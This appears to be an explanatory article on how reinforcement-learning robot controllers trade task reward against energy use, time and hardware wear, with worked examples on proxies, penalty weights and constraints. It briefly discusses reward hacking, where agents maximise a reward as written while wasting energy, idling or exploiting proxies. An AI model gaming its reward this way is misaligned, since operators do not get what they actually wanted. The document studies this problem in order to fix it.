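# How learned agents trade off energy, time and wear against their main task

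## What are secondary requirements, and why does a learning agent ignore them by default?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. Engineers use this method to teach legged robots to walk and drones to fly, and to train language models. The reward normally scores only the agent's main job, for example by distance walked or parcels delivered, and is called the primary task reward.

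A secondary requirement is anything besides the main task that the operator wants to keep low or within bounds, such as energy use, mission time or gearbox wear. These requirements can still be important. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) notes that a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, typically walks for one to four hours on a charge and then needs one to two hours to recharge. A wasteful gait shortens that walking time and can also wear out the actuators, the motor units that move the joints. Commands that switch rapidly back and forth are especially hard on hardware and can dramatically shorten the life of components, according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026).

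### What the agent optimises

The standard vocabulary is small, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, which for a robot might include joint angles, speeds and the battery level. It then picks an action, for instance a torque for every motor. The environment moves to a new state and sends back a reward *r*. The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is the policy, and in most current systems a neural network plays that part. The total reward that a policy collects over an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish) is the return:

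*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the return from a given state or state-action pair. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the policy more likely to choose it again.

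This scheme does account for one secondary requirement, time, even if the designer doesn't specify it. Murphy calculates that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the discount slightly favors finishing sooner. But the discount also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and its value need not correspond to any deadline the operator has.

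Nothing similar pushes the agent to save energy or limit wear. The return adds up the rewards, the critic predicts the return, and the policy is trained on those predictions, so everything depends on the reward. If the reward counts only parcels delivered, training treats two policies that deliver the same number as equal, even if one drains the battery in half the time. If the wasteful policy delivers slightly more, training favours it. The agent has no reason to spare its motors or battery until someone adds a penalty for using them or sets a limit. Murphy stresses that the user has to define the reward, and uses the term reward hacking for cases in which an agent maximises the reward as written but the user doesn't get what they wanted.

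The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that an optimiser whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. A reply, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, objects that this is not obviously true. Extremes are likely when the objective is to make something as large or as small as possible, but less so when the objective only requires a plausible value. The qualification is fair, but it offers little reassurance in robotics, where training usually maximises reward and more force usually earns a little more of it.

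### Bang-bang control

The best-studied symptom is bang-bang control, in which the policy switches rapidly between full force in one direction and full force in the other, with little in between. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a frequent result of training on task reward alone. It can score very well in a simulator, but on a real machine it wastes energy, wears parts and causes vibrations.

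There is a mathematical reason to expect it, which Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, take from optimal control theory. Suppose that a motor command *a* may take any value from −1 to 1, and that it enters the equations of motion linearly, so that twice the command gives twice the push. Let *k* stand for the amount by which one more unit of command, at this instant, would improve the rewards still to come. Let *c*(*a*) be whatever the objective charges for the command. Under a classical result, Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best command at each instant is the one that maximises

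*k* · *a* − *c*(*a*).

Without a penalty on commands, this is a straight line in *a*, so it is highest at one end of the range. The best command is 1 whenever *k* is positive and −1 whenever *k* is negative, however small *k* is, and half throttle is never the uniquely best choice. With a penalty proportional to the size of the command, *c* = |*a*|, the best command is 0 when *k* lies between −1 and 1, and full force when *k* is outside that range. A quadratic penalty, *c* = *a*², turns the line into a curve that peaks at *a* = *k*/2 (or at the nearest end of the range), so moderate commands can be best.

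Seyde and colleagues took four learning algorithms and replaced the usual policy, which can output any command in the range, with one that could output only the two extremes for each motor. They trained both kinds of agent on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks. The restricted agents generally did as well as the ordinary ones, which had often drifted to the extremes on their own. The restriction lowered scores where the benchmark's own reward penalized effort, as in balancing a pole on a cart, because an agent limited to full force cannot make small corrections. But when the researchers combined effort penalties with rewards that came only rarely, the ordinary agents stopped exploring, saved effort and ended with a return of zero.

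Bohez and colleagues measured how much of the effort was unnecessary. They trained one agent on success alone and used a constrained method to train another to use as little force as it could while keeping its success above a set minimum. In the pole-on-a-cart task, they compared the agents over the second half of the episode, when the pole is already up and only needs balancing. The first agent had an average reward of 1.000 and an average control effort of 1.459, while the second had a reward of 0.998 and an effort of 0.013. The first agent used over a hundred times the force for 0.002 more reward. The result was similar for a simulated humanoid that had to stand still, where the first agent had a reward of 0.964 and an effort of 37.2, and the second had a reward of 0.961 and an effort of 5.6.

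In walking, by contrast, effort fell from 26.8 to 21.6 but reward also fell, from 0.953 to 0.869, because the humanoid saved force by slowing down towards the minimum. An operator can eliminate some of an agent's waste with almost no loss of performance, but further cuts make the agent perform worse.

The linear argument does not explain every case of jitter. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues built a toy task in which the agent has to close a gap and the ideal action equals the size of the gap. Extreme commands are wrong for this task, but agents still learned a nearly all-or-nothing policy that kept overshooting and correcting. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), Xie, Karol and Hodgins trace such behaviour to the way agents explore. Training adds random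 noise to the commands to find better ones. Some of the resulting jerky sequences happen to score well, and the policy learns to reproduce them. The policy becomes oversensitive to small changes in its input, and on a physical robot, where sensor readings are noisy, the jitter grows until it is visible.

### What it does to machines

Mysore and colleagues also examined a real drone, a small quadrotor whose learned controller had to follow a pilot's commanded rates of rotation. An earlier system, Neuroflight, did this about as accurately as a conventional hand-tuned controller, with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second compared with 5.01, but it drew 22.87 amperes compared with 8.07. Its oscillating control signal could overheat the motors, and the extra current cut the flight time. After the researchers retrained the network with a term that favoured smooth actions, the drone drew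 4.86 amperes. Its error rose to 9.28 degrees per second, which they considered acceptable for flight.

A finished machine may fail to meet a requirement even when the reward includes it. Neuroflight's designers put a good deal of work into rewarding smoothness in the simulator, but the effect did not carry over to real motors.

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) still describes jitter as a common failure of learned policies on real robots, and reports that smoothing the policy of a four-legged robot made its walk more energy-efficient. The clearest recent measurement comes from a simulated 80-kilogram humanoid that has to copy recorded human movements. Developers of such controllers now routinely include penalties for effort and abrupt commands. *Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed those penalties to test their effect, but kept the penalties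 for exceeding the limits of the joints and motors.

The success rate rose from 98.18% to 99.46% on movements that the controller had not seen in training, and from 91.81% to 95.33% on a harder set. The action rate, which measures how much the commands change from one step to the next, also rose, from 0.54 to 1.46. High-frequency jitter increased on 4,309 of 4,319 clips, so a few violent movements do not account for the change. Jiang and colleagues judged the resulting controller unfit for use on a robot, even though it had the highest success rate of all those they compared.

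The penalties had been limiting the robot's performance, noticeably so on the more athletic movements. But much of the conflict arose because the designers had put the incentive for smoothness in the reward. When the team moved it into a separate term of the training procedure, success on the first set was 98.95% with an action rate of 0.56, nearly as smooth as the original. These results all come from simulation, and the team has not yet published systematic measurements on the physical robot.

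### Stating the other requirements

To include a secondary requirement in training, a designer first needs a cost, a measure of the requirement at each step that is separate from the reward, such as the energy drawn or an easily computed substitute for it. There are four main ways to use this cost. With a fixed penalty, the designer multiplies the cost by a weight chosen before training and subtracts the result from the reward. With a limit, or budget, the designer sets a maximum cost in physical units, and training maximises the return within it. With a priority order, the designer ranks the objectives, so that energy is used only to choose among policies that do the task equally well. The fourth approach produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, and a person chooses among them after seeing the options.

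That set should contain only policies worth choosing, namely the Pareto-optimal ones. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another, and all such policies together form the Pareto front. In Bohez and colleagues' pole-on-a-cart task, the agent trained on success alone averaged a reward of 0.885 with an effort of 1.918 over the full episode, including the initial swing upwards, while the constrained agent averaged 0.891 with 0.302. The first agent is not Pareto-optimal, since the second earned slightly more reward with less effort. Neither of their two walking humanoids beats the other on both objectives, because one walks better and the other uses less effort, so choosing between them requires deciding how much walking performance a unit of effort is worth.

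Sometimes no agent could meet all of the operator's requirements, for example when the battery is old, the day is hot and the order book is full. Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually, predictably and visibly, in an order the operator would accept. A robot degrades gracefully if it slows down as its battery fades, drops the least urgent errands first and reports that it has done so. A robot that keeps up full speed until it stops dead in a corridor does not degrade gracefully, and neither does one that stays at the depot without reporting it.

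In a made-up numerical example, a delivery robot has four policies to choose from, and its operator cares about deliveries and energy use, measured in watt-hours (Wh).

| Policy | Deliveries per mission | Energy per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 10 Wh |
| Slow | 6 | 40 Wh |
| Medium | 7 | 65 Wh |
| Fast | 10 | 100 Wh |

A robot trained only on deliveries learns Fast, whatever the state of the battery. The robot may also pick a policy at random before each mission, for example by tossing a coin to choose between Slow and Fast. Its deliveries and energy use are then averages over many missions, and no single mission has to resemble the average.

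## How are energy use and wear turned into training signals?

A learning algorithm needs a penalty at every time step, but the physics simulators in which most robots train compute motion and forces, not battery drain or gear wear. Designers therefore use proxies, which are easily computed quantities that stand in for energy use and wear. Most energy proxies combine two numbers that the simulator already has for each motor: the torque τ, or turning force, in newton metres (N·m), and the joint's turning speed ω, in radians per second.

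### Measures of energy use

Many reward functions simply penalise squared torque, Στ², where Σ means a sum over all the motors. The square has a physical basis. The current in a motor is proportional to its torque, and the heat that a current produces in a wire grows with the square of the current. Arm, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Multiple Gravity Environments*, give the heat lost in a motor's windings as

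(τ / (*G* · *k*))² · *R*

where *G* is the gear ratio, *k* the torque that the motor produces per ampere and *R* the resistance of the windings. All three are constants, so doubling the torque quadruples the loss. (The heat also warms the motor, which a later section takes up.)

Peri and colleagues used the sum of absolute torques, Σ|τ|, to reduce the current drawn from the battery. They point out that this sum ignores differences between motors and gears. It also ignores speed, although electrical power is current times voltage, and a motor needs more voltage to turn faster.

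Mechanical power, Στω, is the rate at which the motors do work on the joints, so it depends on speed as well as torque. When a leg brakes, torque and speed have opposite signs and their product is negative. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) counts this negative power as zero, assuming the robot cannot recover the energy. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses absolute values, so braking is penalized as much as pushing.

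Neither version works for a robot that holds something still. Suppose that a battery-powered robot holds a heavy crate at arm's length, and that its shoulder motor has to supply 50 N·m. Nothing moves, so ω is 0 and the mechanical power is 50 × 0 = 0. But the motor needs current to keep the crate up, and the current heats the windings. Petrichenko, Lokstein and colleagues (2024), in *Energy Consumption in Robotics*, use a formula that includes this loss:

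*P* = Στω + *c* · Στ² + *P*₀

Here *c* depends on the motors' resistance and torque constant, and *P*₀ is the steady draw of the electronics. They measured a Franka robot arm in eight motionless poses and found *c* = 0.0036 watts per (N·m)² and *P*₀ = 88 watts. At that *c*, the shoulder motor turns 0.0036 × 50² = 9 watts into heat while it holds the crate. The table compares holding the crate with lifting it at 1 radian per second, leaving out the electronics.

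| Measure | Holding still | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | 2,500 (N·m)² | 2,500 (N·m)² |
| Absolute torque | 50 N·m | 50 N·m |
| Mechanical power | 0 W | 50 W |
| Mechanical power plus winding heat | 9 W | 59 W |

The loss is easy to measure on a real robot. While a Unitree Go2 stood in place, two controllers that Peri and colleagues had trained to use less torque drew 27% and 31% less current than one trained in the same way without an energy term. There was almost no mechanical power for a penalty to reduce. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) estimates energy from mechanical work, so it leaves standing out of its energy results.

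Two proxies can also rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders. *PhySA* (2026) compares two controllers for a simulated humanoid over eight paired runs. The new controller used 6% more torque than the old one, but its joints moved 35% more slowly, and mechanical power fell from 1,000 to 569 watts. Scoring by torque would therefore favor the old controller, even though it used more power.

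Torque penalties also sometimes produce strange gaits. In Peri and colleagues' early experiments, one four-legged robot raised its body as high as it could, which lowered the torque but forced it to take short, rapid steps. Another walked on two legs and dragged the other two. But a high stance can be useful. Arm and colleagues' robot saved power mainly by standing tall, because nearly straight legs need less torque to carry the body.

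For machines that combine different kinds of motor, even command size is a poor measure of energy use. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) studies a robot with both wheels and propellers. A penalty on command size would be the same for equally large wheel and propeller commands, although they draw different amounts of power, so the reward uses a separately calibrated power curve for each. Penalising command size can even raise power use, as a later section reports for an underwater robot.

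### Fitting the measure to the battery

In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with measurements. They recorded battery current while a four-legged robot walked, and trained a neural network to predict the current from the motors' torques and speeds. They then retrained the policy in simulation with the predicted current as a penalty.

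Such a network is reliable only for movements like those in its data, and training may push the policy towards movements for which the network wrongly predicts a low current. The team therefore limited how far each round of training could change the policy, tested the new policies on the robot and refitted the network with the new data. Net battery power fell by 24% to 28% at three walking speeds. It fell by only 5% to 12% when the team retrained the same starting policy using a formula instead of the network, even though the formula added winding heat to mechanical power.

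Arm and colleagues compared a reward based on mechanical power and winding heat with a common set of penalties on squared torque, joint acceleration and abrupt commands. In simulation, the power-based reward cut the power used for walking from 66.6 to 39.9 watts, or 40%. On the real robot, it cut power from 30.4 to 23.4 watts, or 23%. The simulated estimates correctly showed which policy used less power, but they overstated both the consumption and the saving.

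These figures leave out the 77 watts that the robot's computer, router and motor controllers draw whether or not it walks. With them included, the saving on the real robot shrinks to about 6.5%.

An arm's fixed power draw can reverse the effect of an energy penalty. On Petrichenko and colleagues' arm, it made up about 95% of the power used during a movement. A horizontal movement used 814 joules when it lasted 8.6 seconds and 312 joules when it lasted 3.2 seconds. An agent penalized only for motor power can therefore learn to move the arm slowly and use more energy in total.

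To compare robots of different sizes and speeds, researchers often report the cost of transport, which is power divided by weight and speed:

*P* / (*m* · *g* · *v*)

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *v* the walking speed. The result depends on what goes into *P*. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) uses simulated mechanical power. *Passive knee flexion increases forward impulse of the trailing leg* (2024) uses measured motor current times supply voltage, minus the idle draw. Arm and colleagues' robot weighs 15.65 kilograms and walked at 0.4 metres per second, which gives a cost of transport of 0.38 for walking power alone and 1.63 with the electronics included. The formula also breaks down at zero speed, so it suits the evaluation of a whole walk better than a penalty at every step.

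### Penalties for wear

Wear builds up over months and few robots have a sensor for it, so most designers penalise the movements they expect to cause it. Arm and colleagues' standard set of penalties is typical. At each step, it subtracts from the reward 0.08 times the squared change in the commands (the action rate) and 0.0000008 times the squared joint accelerations. For walking, both of their rewards also subtract 0.6 times the squared speed at which a foot hits the ground, but none of these weights is tied to hours of gearbox life.

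Penalties on impacts may also save energy. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* reports that, in simulation, a reward term for softer impacts lowered the cost of transport by up to 20%, and that lower power coincided with lower joint loads.

A wear law from engineering gives the cost a more definite meaning. Under Archard's law, the volume of material a sliding surface loses is proportional to the load on it and the distance it slides. Jha, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, modelled wear on the shaft of a simulated electric motor with a simplified form of the law, in which the wear added at each step depends only on how fast the shaft turns. They ran this model forward at constant voltage to predict the remaining useful life, the time left until wear reaches a failure threshold. The reward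 penalised current, speed and voltage, as well as the squared difference between the predicted life and the life the operator wanted.

At full voltage, the simulated motor failed after 3.4 seconds. The learned controller made it last about 9 seconds, the target. These times are short because the researchers chose the constants for convenience. But if wear depends only on speed, total wear is proportional to total rotation, and the shaft makes the same number of turns before it fails under any controller. The motor lasted longer only because it ran more slowly. To show that a controller can get more work out of a part, a model has to include the load.

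### From stress to remaining life

Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, used such a model. Their robot arm had to push a 2-kilogram cylinder across a carpet or open a door with a general-purpose tool. Several parts of the tool could do the job, but some were thinner than others. They trained the policy in simulation, and after each attempt the software estimated the damage to the tool in four steps.

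1. Finite-element analysis divides a digital model of the tool into many small elements. From the recorded forces, it calculates how the stress in each element rose and fell during the attempt.
2. Rainflow counting turns this irregular history into a list of cycles. If the stress rises from 0 to 60, dips to 50 and then rises to 90, the algorithm counts the dip as a separate cycle of size 10 and removes it. What remains is one long rise of 90, which counts as half a cycle.
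3. A curve for the material gives the number of cycles of each size that it can survive, *N*. Miner's rule then adds up the fractions of life used: *D* = Σ *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of cycles counted at that size. An element fails in theory when *D* reaches 1.
4. The remaining life of an element is 1/*D* − 1, measured in repetitions of the same attempt. The tool lasts only as long as its weakest element.

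Suppose one attempt puts an element through ten cycles of a size the material can survive 20,000 times, and one larger cycle that it can survive 2,000 times. Then *D* is 10/20,000 + 1/2,000 = 0.001, and the element should last another 999 attempts.

The estimate is available only after the attempt ends, and nobody knows in advance what counts as a long life for a given tool. Wu and colleagues therefore scored each result against the range of recent successful attempts, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They added the score to the task reward only if the robot had completed the task, because otherwise it could score well by leaving the tool unused. In the pushing task, the last step received the full score and each earlier step received 95% of the amount given to the next step, which helped the agent connect early choices of contact point with later damage.

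In simulation, four tools in the pushing task had estimated lives 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as with a policy trained on the task alone, with only a small loss of accuracy. In the door task, two tools had estimated lives 4.61 and 6.49 times as long, and both policies always opened the door.

The researchers also trained a policy to minimise the torque at the end of the arm. This policy lengthened the life of three tools but did poorly on the fourth, because the contact points that needed little torque were also where the stress inside the tool was highest. A force penalty cannot account for this because it contains no information about the tool's shape.

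Wu and colleagues then had a real robot arm use 3D-printed plastic tools until the tools broke. The table gives the average number of successful runs in three trials.

| Task | Trained on the task alone | Trained on task and tool life |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

"Over" means the researchers stopped the trials before the tool broke. The fractures generally appeared where the simulation had predicted the shortest life, which supports the stress model as well as the policy. But the team had cut small notches into the tools to make them fail sooner, so the ratios may not apply to intact tools. The policy also cannot change its technique as a tool weakens, because the stress calculation runs only in simulation.

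### Why battery ageing needs a memory

Rainflow counting is also a standard way to estimate battery ageing, with the state of charge in place of stress. The damage from a cycle grows faster than its depth. A common formula for the damage is α · e^(β*d*), where *d* is the depth as a fraction of full charge and α and β depend on the type of battery.

Training on this formula is difficult because the wear an action causes depends on what came before. Suppose a battery at 50% charge is about to discharge by another 10 percentage points. If its last peak was at 90%, the discharge deepens a swing from 40 to 50 points. If the last peak was at 55%, the swing grows from 5 to 15 points. With β at 1.3, the discharge causes 58% more wear in the first case, although the charge level and the action are the same in both. An agent that observes only the present charge cannot predict this wear. The designer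 could wait until a cycle closes to apply the penalty, but it would then come long after most of the actions that caused it.

Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, gave the agent a memory. They added to its observations the charge levels at the last three turning points, where the battery had switched between charging and discharging. These are enough to apply the rainflow rule. At each step the agent pays for the growth of the current swing:

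α · e^(β|*c* + *b* − *s*|) − α · e^(β|*c* − *s*|)

where *c* is the present charge, *b* the change in this step and *s* the charge at the latest turning point. Kwon and Zhu present a proof that these payments add up exactly to the cost of the full cycles. The proof takes the cost at the start of a swing to be zero, whereas the formula makes it α. The payments therefore leave out a fixed amount for each new swing, and the agent pays too little for frequent shallow ones.

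The method still did better than an older approximation that assigns a fixed ageing cost to each unit of energy moved. Kwon and Zhu tested both on a simulated 200-kilowatt-hour battery, using real electricity prices and grid-operator signals. The agent with the memory earned a higher total reward in 73% of the test runs, and in 82% when they doubled the cost of ageing. Most of the gain came from reduced ageing.

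Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, use nearly the same training signal but openly treat it as a proxy. Their agent divides a grid operator's requests between two batteries. It measures each swing from the most recent turning point that still matters, and the researchers calculate the rainflow damage only afterwards. For the largest pair of batteries, with recorded grid signals, the agent caused total damage of 0.0068, compared with 0.0151 for a rule that split each request by capacity and 0.0087 for a greedy rule that chose the best proxy score one step at a time. The agent and the greedy rule caused identical damage for four of the eleven pairs tested.

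Srinivasa and colleagues report both the proxy and the damage, and the two do not always rank the methods the same way. In nine tests with an artificial signal, the greedy rule always had a better total proxy score than the split by capacity, but caused more rainflow damage in seven. The learned agent had the best proxy score in all nine, but in one it caused more damage than either rule.

### Does a lower proxy mean a longer life?

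Researchers can check an energy proxy in minutes with a current meter; Arm and colleagues averaged each measurement over 15 seconds. Checking wear means running hardware until it fails, which researchers seldom do. *PhySA* argues that slower joints will wear less despite the extra torque, and *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* assumes that an efficient gait prolongs hardware life, but neither measures wear. The battery studies calculated ageing from a model and did not age any batteries.

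Some recent work deals with parts that are already worn. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) trains simulated robots to estimate how weak each joint has become and to shift effort to the healthy ones. It simulates a worn joint by scaling down the commands sent to it. The training helps a robot keep working with a weak joint, but it does not show which behaviors weakened the joint.

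Wu and colleagues ran their tools to failure, but compared their policy only with one trained on the task alone. They did not test the torque-minimising policy on the real arm, so it is unclear how much of the extra tool life a simple force penalty would have achieved. Many walking robots are trained with penalties on abrupt commands and accelerations, but none of these studies ran a comparable test of those penalties, which would involve running identical gearboxes to failure under two policies.

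## What happens when a requirement is a penalty in the reward?

The simplest of the four approaches is the fixed penalty, under which the agent receives at each step

*r* − *w* · *c*

where *r* is the primary task reward, *c* the cost and *w* the weight. Over a whole episode, leaving discounting aside, these payments add up to the return minus *w* times the total cost. The agent again has a single number to maximise, so any standard algorithm can train it.

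The weight sets how much task reward one unit of *c* cancels. Suppose that the delivery robot from the first section earns 1 for each delivery and that *c* is its energy use in watt-hours. At a weight of 0.1, each watt-hour subtracts 0.1 from the score, so another delivery improves the score only if it takes less than 10 Wh. The table gives the scores of the robot's four policies at three weights.

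| Policy | Deliveries | Energy | Score at *w* = 0.05 | Score at *w* = 0.1 | Score at *w* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 10 Wh | −0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Slow | 6 | 40 Wh | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Medium | 7 | 65 Wh | 3.75 | 0.5 | −9.25 |
| Fast | 10 | 100 Wh | 5 | 0 | −15 |

Fast scores best at a weight *w* of 0.05, Slow at 0.1 and Idle at 0.25. Fast makes 4 more deliveries than Slow but uses 60 Wh more, so the two tie when 60*w* = 4, or *w* = 1/15 (about 0.067). Slow makes 6 more deliveries than Idle and uses 30 Wh more, so they tie at *w* = 1/5. Training therefore selects Fast below 1/15, Slow between 1/15 and 1/5, and Idle above 1/5, where the robot stays at the depot.

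Behaviour therefore changes in jumps. Raising the weight from 0.07 to 0.19 has no effect, while lowering it from 0.07 to 0.06 increases the robot's energy use from 40 to 100 Wh per mission.

No weight ever selects Medium. It beats Slow only when the weight is below 0.04, so that one extra delivery is worth more than the extra 25 Wh it uses. It beats Fast only when the weight is above 0.086, so that the 35 Wh it saves is worth more than the three deliveries it gives up. But no other single policy beats Medium on both deliveries and energy, and an operator whose battery holds 70 Wh would want Medium.

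### The geometry of a weighted sum

Each policy is a point on a graph with energy on the horizontal axis and deliveries on the vertical axis. Policies with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope *w*, and the best policy is on the highest such line that reaches a point. No value of *w* makes Medium the best policy, because Medium lies below the line from Slow to Fast. At 65 Wh, that line is at 7.67 deliveries, and Medium makes only 7.

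The robot can fill the dent by randomising between Slow and Fast. If it uses Slow on seven missions out of twelve and Fast on the other five, it averages 65 Wh and 7.67 deliveries, which is better than Medium. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the achievable combinations of returns form a convex set when policies may randomise their actions, so every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. They also prove that every Pareto-optimal point in such a set is optimal for some choice of weights. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that these sets had irregular shapes, so weighted sums would miss some good policies.

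The convexity comes from describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does. The policy's return and cost are both linear in these frequencies. The frequencies must satisfy a set of linear equations, which ensure that the agent leaves each state as often as it arrives there. An average of two valid sets of frequencies satisfies the same equations, and some policy that randomises its action at each step produces it.

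The corners of the convex set belong to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. For almost every weight, the optimal policy is at a corner. The policies along an edge between two corners are optimal only at the weight that matches the edge's slope, where they all tie. For the delivery robot, this weight is 1/15, and Slow, Fast and every mixture of the two score 3.33. An operator who wants an average of 65 Wh needs the seven-to-five mixture, but at this weight it scores no higher than Fast on every mission, so the reward doesn't steer training towards it.

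The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) discusses this mistake under the name "scalarization fallacy": a designer who somehow knew the ideal weight could still end up with a policy that breaks the limit. The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses at random, Alice gets the same average result whatever she does, even if she always plays rock. Her best reason to randomise is that Bob could otherwise change his strategy, and a fixed weight cannot change. (The next section describes methods that adjust the weight during training.)

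Ding and colleagues analyse a two-state problem in which the only policy that maximises reward within the limit takes one of two actions with probability two-thirds. When a penalty with any fixed weight replaces the limit, there is an optimal policy that never randomises, and standard algorithms often return that policy.

Lu and colleagues point out that aiming for the exact weight is unworkable in practice, because a tiny error leads back to a corner. To fix this, they add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward. This bends the flat edges outwards, so that a small change in the weight produces a small change in behaviour. The quadratic effort penalty in the first section had a similar effect on motor commands.

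Randomising also has drawbacks. The mixture of Slow and Fast averages 65 Wh, but five missions in twelve need 100 Wh, and a robot with a 70 Wh battery would run flat on each of them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that chance decisions are hard to explain and that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them. The amount of randomness can be small, since with a single limit some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. Ruling it out altogether makes the computation much harder, because even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases.

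### Is a penalty equivalent to a limit?

In *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the most systematic case against fixed penalty weights. They argue that a penalised problem may not have the same solution as the problem with a limit, that the right weight takes a lot of work to find, and that a penalty lets people relax a requirement without anyone noticing.

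Their example for the lack of equivalence uses a single number *x* between 0 and π/2. The task is to make cos *x* as small as possible while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is *x* = π/6, where the cosine is 0.87. The penalised version minimises

cos *x* + *w* · sin *x*

and its solution always lies at one end of the range. If *w* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. If *w* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, so the solution gives up performance to stay further below the limit than necessary. At *w* = 1 the two ends tie. No weight gives π/6, for the same reason that no weight gives Medium.

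The result depends on *x* having a single fixed value. If *x* can be random and the limit applies to the average sine, choosing 0 or π/2 with equal probability gives an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, well below 0.87. By the convexity result, reinforcement learning with randomised policies and limits on average cost always behaves like this random case. Some weight therefore makes the best policy within the limit optimal, so the objection that no such weight may exist does not apply. However, the same weight also makes other policies optimal, including some that break the limit.

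The complaint applies in full to an operator who needs one predictable behaviour, or who needs every mission to stay within the limit. It may also apply to neural-network policies. The proof is about the set of all randomised policies, but a given network can represent only some of them, so the set that training can reach may still have dents.

### The cost of finding a weight

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the reward and the cost. If the delivery robot's designer switches from watt-hours to joules, a weight of 0.1 has to become 0.000028 to have the same effect. Ramirez and colleagues add that the effect of changing a weight is hard to predict, that a good value for one task may fail on another, and that several weights have to be set together. Testing each choice of weights takes a full training run.

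In one of their examples, at least half of a network's connections had to be zero. A search that repeatedly halved the range of possible penalty weights needed seven training runs to come within one percentage point of that target. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The team tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of at most 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. Of those six, the one closest to the target had an accuracy of 74%, while a method that adjusts the weight during training reached 84% at the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and about 2 might well have found a suitable weight, but their point is that someone would have to run it.

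Peri and colleagues ran a similar test of their torque penalty on simulated robots, comparing weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 with training on the task alone. When a dog had to run, the two smallest weights changed the torque but left the return about as high as it was without a penalty. At 0.1 the dog crawled instead of running, and its return was low. The same weight worked well when the dog only had to walk. For a humanoid learning to sit, 0.01 and 0.1 gave equally good results.

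This is probably because running takes more torque than walking, so the same penalty weight takes a larger share of the reward. The sweep is consistent with a robot abandoning its task once the penalty is large enough. But the researchers tested no weights between 0.01 and 0.1, so it is unclear whether the robot dog's behaviour would have changed suddenly or gradually.

On a real four-legged robot, the best weight Peri and colleagues found by hand was 0.0002, one five-hundredth of the value that worked for the walking dog. The two experiments used different algorithms and rewards, so a weight that worked in one was no guide to the other. A controller trained without the penalty took large, unsafe jumps and failed to cover a test distance of 12 feet. Peri and colleagues' own method, explained in a later section, removes the weight.

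An agent's success also depends on the other terms in the reward. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) studies simulated human arms that reach for targets. Effort weights of about 2 or more tended to lower the success rate, though the exact level depended on the effort measure. The agents could also fail when the weight on distance to the target was too small, which happened at 1 or less with one effort measure and at 0.2 or less with another. A designer who switches to a better energy proxy may therefore have to retune the whole reward.

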